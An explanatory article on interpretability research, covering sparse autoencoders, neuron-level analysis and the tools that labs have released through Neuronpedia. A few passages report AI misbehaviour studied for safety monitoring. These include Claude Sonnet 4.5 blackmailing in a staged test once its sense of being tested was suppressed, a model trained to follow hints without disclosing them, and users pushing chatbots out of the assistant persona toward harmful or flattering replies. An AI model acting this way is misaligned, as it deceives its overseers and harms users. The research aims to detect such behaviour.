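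The audit also weakens some of the original evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because both rejected tests belong to the group on which these SAEs did so well. Their lead in SynthSAEBench does not depend on those tests, so the conclusion probably still holds.

### How do SAEs compare with simpler methods?

The more damaging results came from comparing SAEs with other methods rather than with each other. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in early 2025, compared ways of steering a model. Prompting the model worked better than using an SAE feature. So did difference in means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

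Part of the trouble may be choosing the right feature. Researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike from their top examples and output words. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when they suppressed it. One group, for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that all appeared to be about blue. A test that picks features by their labels may therefore understate what the SAE could do with better-chosen features. But someone using the SAE also has to choose a feature, which is much harder than writing a prompt.

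SAEs did no better at detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations. The tests used conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts, but the ordinary classifiers did better. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, until simple methods gave similar results. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that SAEs repeatedly seemed better, but the advantage disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong alternative. The researchers had wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes the result more convincing.

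Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope in 2024, reached a similar conclusion. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". In December 2025, Neel Nanda and the rest of the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular safety problems directly.

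These comparisons leave little reason to use an SAE to detect a concept that a researcher can already describe and find examples of. They are less informative about whether SAEs help researchers discover new concepts. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. There is less evidence for or against SAEs as a discovery tool, perhaps because it is harder to score a method on finding things that nobody was looking for.

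### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, as the low scores in OpenAI's 2023 project suggested. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than those scores suggested, which would remove the main reason for training SAEs.

In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, by then at Goodfire, led a larger study of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 10 November. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations.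 They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by what the neuron was doing in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

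Their colleague Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that networks do not pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles", the positive or negative side of a neuron, have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In Cammarata's view, a neuron grows by adding related meanings. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If most neurons grow like this, an SAE has little to untangle.

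Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. Within days, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) replied to both Goodfire pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, arguing that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Because safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, the user asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same objection applies to SAEs, whose features and labels also come from a sample of text.

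Further evidence came later in November from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and the other about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", which refers to the tool John the Ripper in the first prompt and the Gospel's author in the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

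The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they have much the same weakness as SAEs when good labels are available. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Their advantage over SAEs is that they are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train anything or worry about how accurately an SAE reproduces the model's activations.

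### Where SAEs are still in use

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to monitor activations directly. SAEs were central to the older goal, but they are also one way to read activations, so the change does not by itself rule them out.

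Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers there usually start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for the features that were active. These features can point to a general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use them to monitor other conversations or to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. The comparisons with probes did not test this kind of discovery.

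Interpreting SAE features is slow work because even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. In a project for the Fellows Program, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

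The averaged features were less accurate at picking out the right turn from a set of ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often name specific words in the text. But a judge model chose the averaged features as the better description of the whole turn 77% of the time. An auditor with many conversations to check might well accept the loss of detail.

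## What have AI labs released through Neuronpedia, and how well do those tools work?

AI labs use Neuronpedia to let outsiders try new interpretability methods without installing anything. The lab supplies the method, and often code and trained weights, while Neuronpedia provides the web pages, computing and hosting. HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads, is typical. Anthropic published a reference version of the code on GitHub, *headvis*, which it does not maintain. Neuronpedia ran the method on open models and put the results online.

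These are the main releases:

| Date | Release | Developer | Models on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 |
| May 2025 | circuit-tracer | Anthropic Fellows | Gemma 2 2B, then Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, all sizes |
| January 2026 | Assistant Axis | Anthropic Fellows and MATS | Llama 3.3 70B |
| April 2026 | Attention tracing | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Qwen3 1.7B |
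| April 2026 | Weight-sparse transformer | OpenAI | A small OpenAI model for Python code |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| June 2026 | HeadVis | Anthropic | 37 models |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Anthropic | 36 models at first |

### Gemma Scope

The first Gemma Scope was the collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 that Decode set out to label in 2024. Researchers used it to study hallucination, among other things. Its successor covers the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far. Building the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, and they have over a trillion parameters in total.

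The collection is so large because DeepMind trained SAEs at three points in every layer, for the basic and chat versions of each model size. The standard SAEs have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, according to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The team suggests that most people start with the 262,000-feature SAEs, in the version with 30 to 60 features active per token. The team also used a form of Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, the fault that Chanin and Bloom described.

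Neuronpedia has dashboards for more than 64 million of the features. One feature, in the 27B chat model, is labelled "the concept of drift". Neuronpedia looked for its strongest examples in 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, mostly from chatbot conversations. That is about 122 million tokens, compared with 3.1 million for the GPT-2 feature about blog posts, so rare uses of a feature are much more likely to appear on its page. Visitors to the demo can also use features to steer the model. In DeepMind's example, turning on a set of "pirate" features makes the model stop denying that it has preferences and say that it enjoys plundering.

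Gemma Scope 2 inherits the general weaknesses of SAEs, but the team still hoped that others would find it useful.

### Tracing the steps of an answer

A feature dashboard describes one feature at a time, but a model's answer usually depends on many features in several layers. In May 2025, two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, which draws an attribution graph of how features influence each other on one prompt. The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which relies on transcoders.

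In each layer of a transformer, the attention heads work first, and then a small network called the MLP processes each token separately. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. In the simplest version, its loss differs from an SAE's only in the target:

loss = ‖m − m̂‖² + λS

Here m is the real output of the MLP, m̂ is the transcoder's prediction and S is the sparsity penalty, as before. A trained transcoder can replace the MLP, giving researchers a short list of features instead of a computation that is hard to read. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts what its features contribute to the MLPs of later layers. This makes the graphs simpler but the transcoder harder to train.

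To build the graph, the program runs the model on the prompt and holds the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they took. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from the transcoders' errors, so the program can calculate each contribution exactly. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of an "Austin" feature, the graph has an arrow of weight 2 from "Texas" to "Austin". By default, the arrows lead to the ten most likely next tokens, or to fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

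The full graph is too dense to read, so the program removes weak nodes and arrows. The user then reads the dashboards of the remaining features and groups similar ones, mostly by hand.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could get to "Austin" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from texts that mention both. The graph for Gemma 2 2B contains a group of Texas features between the two cities, which suggests the first explanation. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested it by steering the groups on Neuronpedia:

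| Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Each answer fits the proposed circuit. Without the "capital" step, the model identifies the state and answers with its name. Without "Texas", it answers with the capital of the wrong state (Albany, New York). General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause such orderly mistakes. Hanna and colleagues got a similar result when they suppressed the Texas features and boosted California ones. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, while "Sacramento" rose to 30% and became the top answer.

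Lin called his results pretty strong evidence, but not proof. They show that the Texas features can change the answer, but the model may also use a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The changes were also extreme enough that the model may have behaved in ways it otherwise would not. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas activations by −4, but a feature's activation is never negative in normal use. The circuit describes only one prompt, and nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into a general account of how a model does a task.

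A graph may also omit important steps if much of the influence in it comes from the transcoders' errors. Because the program holds attention fixed, the graph often leaves out the features that determine which earlier words the model attends to.

In August 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly published a report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including Lin and Tigges, wrote it. Four of the teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder, which Lin thought would have taken a single team much longer. The collaboration also produced free cross-layer transcoders for two small models and a program for training more of them on modest hardware.

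OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, addressed the attention problem with graphs that also split attention into sparse features. These graphs, on Neuronpedia since April 2026, list the pairs of features that make the model attend from one word to another. HeadVis gives a simpler view of attention. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, demonstrate it on a text that repeats the name of a beetle, "Glenea anticepunctata". At each piece of the name, one head in Qwen3.5 0.8B attends to the piece that came next in the previous mention, which helps the model complete the name. The site found this head by ranking all 192 heads in the model by how strongly they show this pattern. But a head's attention pattern only shows where it reads from, so researchers need other tests to measure how much the head affects the output.

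OpenAI trained a small model for Python code in which most weights are zero, to make the model itself easier to interpret. Each neuron has few connections to follow, and visitors to Neuronpedia can trace what flows into and out of it. One neuron, for instance, has strong positive activations on the keyword "for" and strong negative ones on the function "sorted". Lin and colleagues warned that the work was not yet fully validated and that researchers should use it with care. The site still labels the release "Beta".

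### Keeping a chatbot in character

Companies train chatbots to write as a helpful assistant, but the models can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracks this shift. Users can deliberately push a model away from the assistant end of the axis, and some ordinary conversations do so gradually.

Neuronpedia's demo shows the normal Llama 3.3 70B side by side with a version in which the site limits how far the activations can move along the axis. In the prepared examples, the limited version gives less harmful and less flattering replies. Visitors can also try to break it with their own conversations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) encourages them to, and describes it as "not unbreakable". A handful of chosen conversations can't show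 how often the limit fails, or how often it spoils a harmless request such as writing lines for a villain.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method. Kantamneni had earlier led the study in which ordinary classifiers outperformed SAEs.

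An NLA is a pair of language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activations from that description alone. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the recreated activations match the originals more closely. The description serves the same purpose as the list of feature activations in an SAE, but nobody has to label it afterwards.

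Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the model under study. Anthropic therefore first trained them on activations, each paired with Claude's summary of the text up to that point, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

Visitors to Neuronpedia can chat with Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, click on a token and read the description. They can also edit the model's reply, for example by changing "cat" to "dog", and see how the description changes. Bloom suggested this feature after he left Decode.

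There is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents with NLAs did better than those with other tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal information that a model fails to report when asked. The researchers asked Qwen3 8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given the descriptions.

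But an NLA's descriptions can also contain made-up claims, as Lin and Chanin warned in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) when they added it to the site. The reward depends only on whether the second model can recreate the activations, so a false sentence can score as well as a true one if it carries the same information. Slava Chalnev, who had independently developed a similar method, found that its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign of coordination between the two models rather than of good descriptions.

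Researchers in the MATS programme trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B that started from implausible statements instead of Claude's summaries. After training, it recreated the activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible statements also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. Qwen2.5 7B is fairly small, and larger models may do better, but the results suggest that NLA descriptions are readable largely because of the initial summaries, and that later training does little to keep them true.

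*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that names in particular were mostly false. It added a reward for factual accuracy, which reportedly helped. For now, a description seems best used as a lead. A theme that recurs across several tokens deserves some attention, but a specific name or fact needs a separate check.

Lin and Chanin also tried giving the verbaliser the direction of an SAE feature instead of real activations. This sometimes produced a sensible label and could make labelling cheaper, but they said they had no idea why it worked.

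### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, turns a model's activations into a ranked list of single words. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, by estimating what the model's later layers usually do. The logit lens leaves those layers out, as do Neuronpedia's lists of top output words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it as follows. They take the residual stream h at one token in a given layer and work out how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many tokens and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

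J = average of (change in final residual stream ÷ change in h)

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

W holds the model's vector for each word in its vocabulary, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens. The average picks out words that the activations make more likely across many contexts, whether or not the model is about to write them.

The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" partway through the model. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", Claude answered "6". Neuronpedia has a similar example with a Qwen model, and visitors can make such swaps themselves. Neuronpedia noticed that swaps in smaller models easily go too far, so users should change fewer layers.

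Gurnee and colleagues argue that these directions form a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Two experiments support the comparison. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in Claude, its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. They also removed the most active of these directions throughout a text. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic says none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

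The company also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In a staged test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model normally never blackmails anyone in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed these and related words. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test.

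Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepted that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to part of it. He had reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are probably not peculiar to Claude. He expected the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He took no firm view on the global workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark, but pointed out that the brain keeps a thought active through loops of signals, which a language model largely lacks.

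The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next word from its middle layers, in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead, which it should be good at. The tester used at most 150 passages to calculate the lens, but this probably doesn't explain the failure, since Nanda found that ten can be enough. The choice of model is a likelier reason, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues also studied much larger models and left open whether small ones have a workspace at all. The result is a good reason not to rely on the Jacobian lens in very small models, but it is only weak evidence about large ones.

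A test of Neuronpedia's own lens for Qwen2.5 7B is more relevant to safety. The model had learned to follow hints without mentioning them, and the tester used the lens to detect when this happened. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. That lead was smaller than the tester had required in advance, so it is still unclear whether the lens adds much to reading the transcript.

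Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. It can show only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Harmful behaviour that had become automatic might also bypass the workspace. In October 2026, Neuronpedia introduced an improved version, the J++ Lens.

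### Which models the tools reach

All these methods need access to a model's activations, so Neuronpedia can offer them only for models whose weights are public. Its models include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT. Visitors can try the Jacobian lens on Qwen, for example, but they cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

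Neuronpedia's home page features five releases from 2026. Four come from Anthropic or its fellows: the Assistant Axis, NLAs, HeadVis and the Jacobian lens. The fifth is OpenMOSS's attention tracing. Anthropic also helps fund Neuronpedia.
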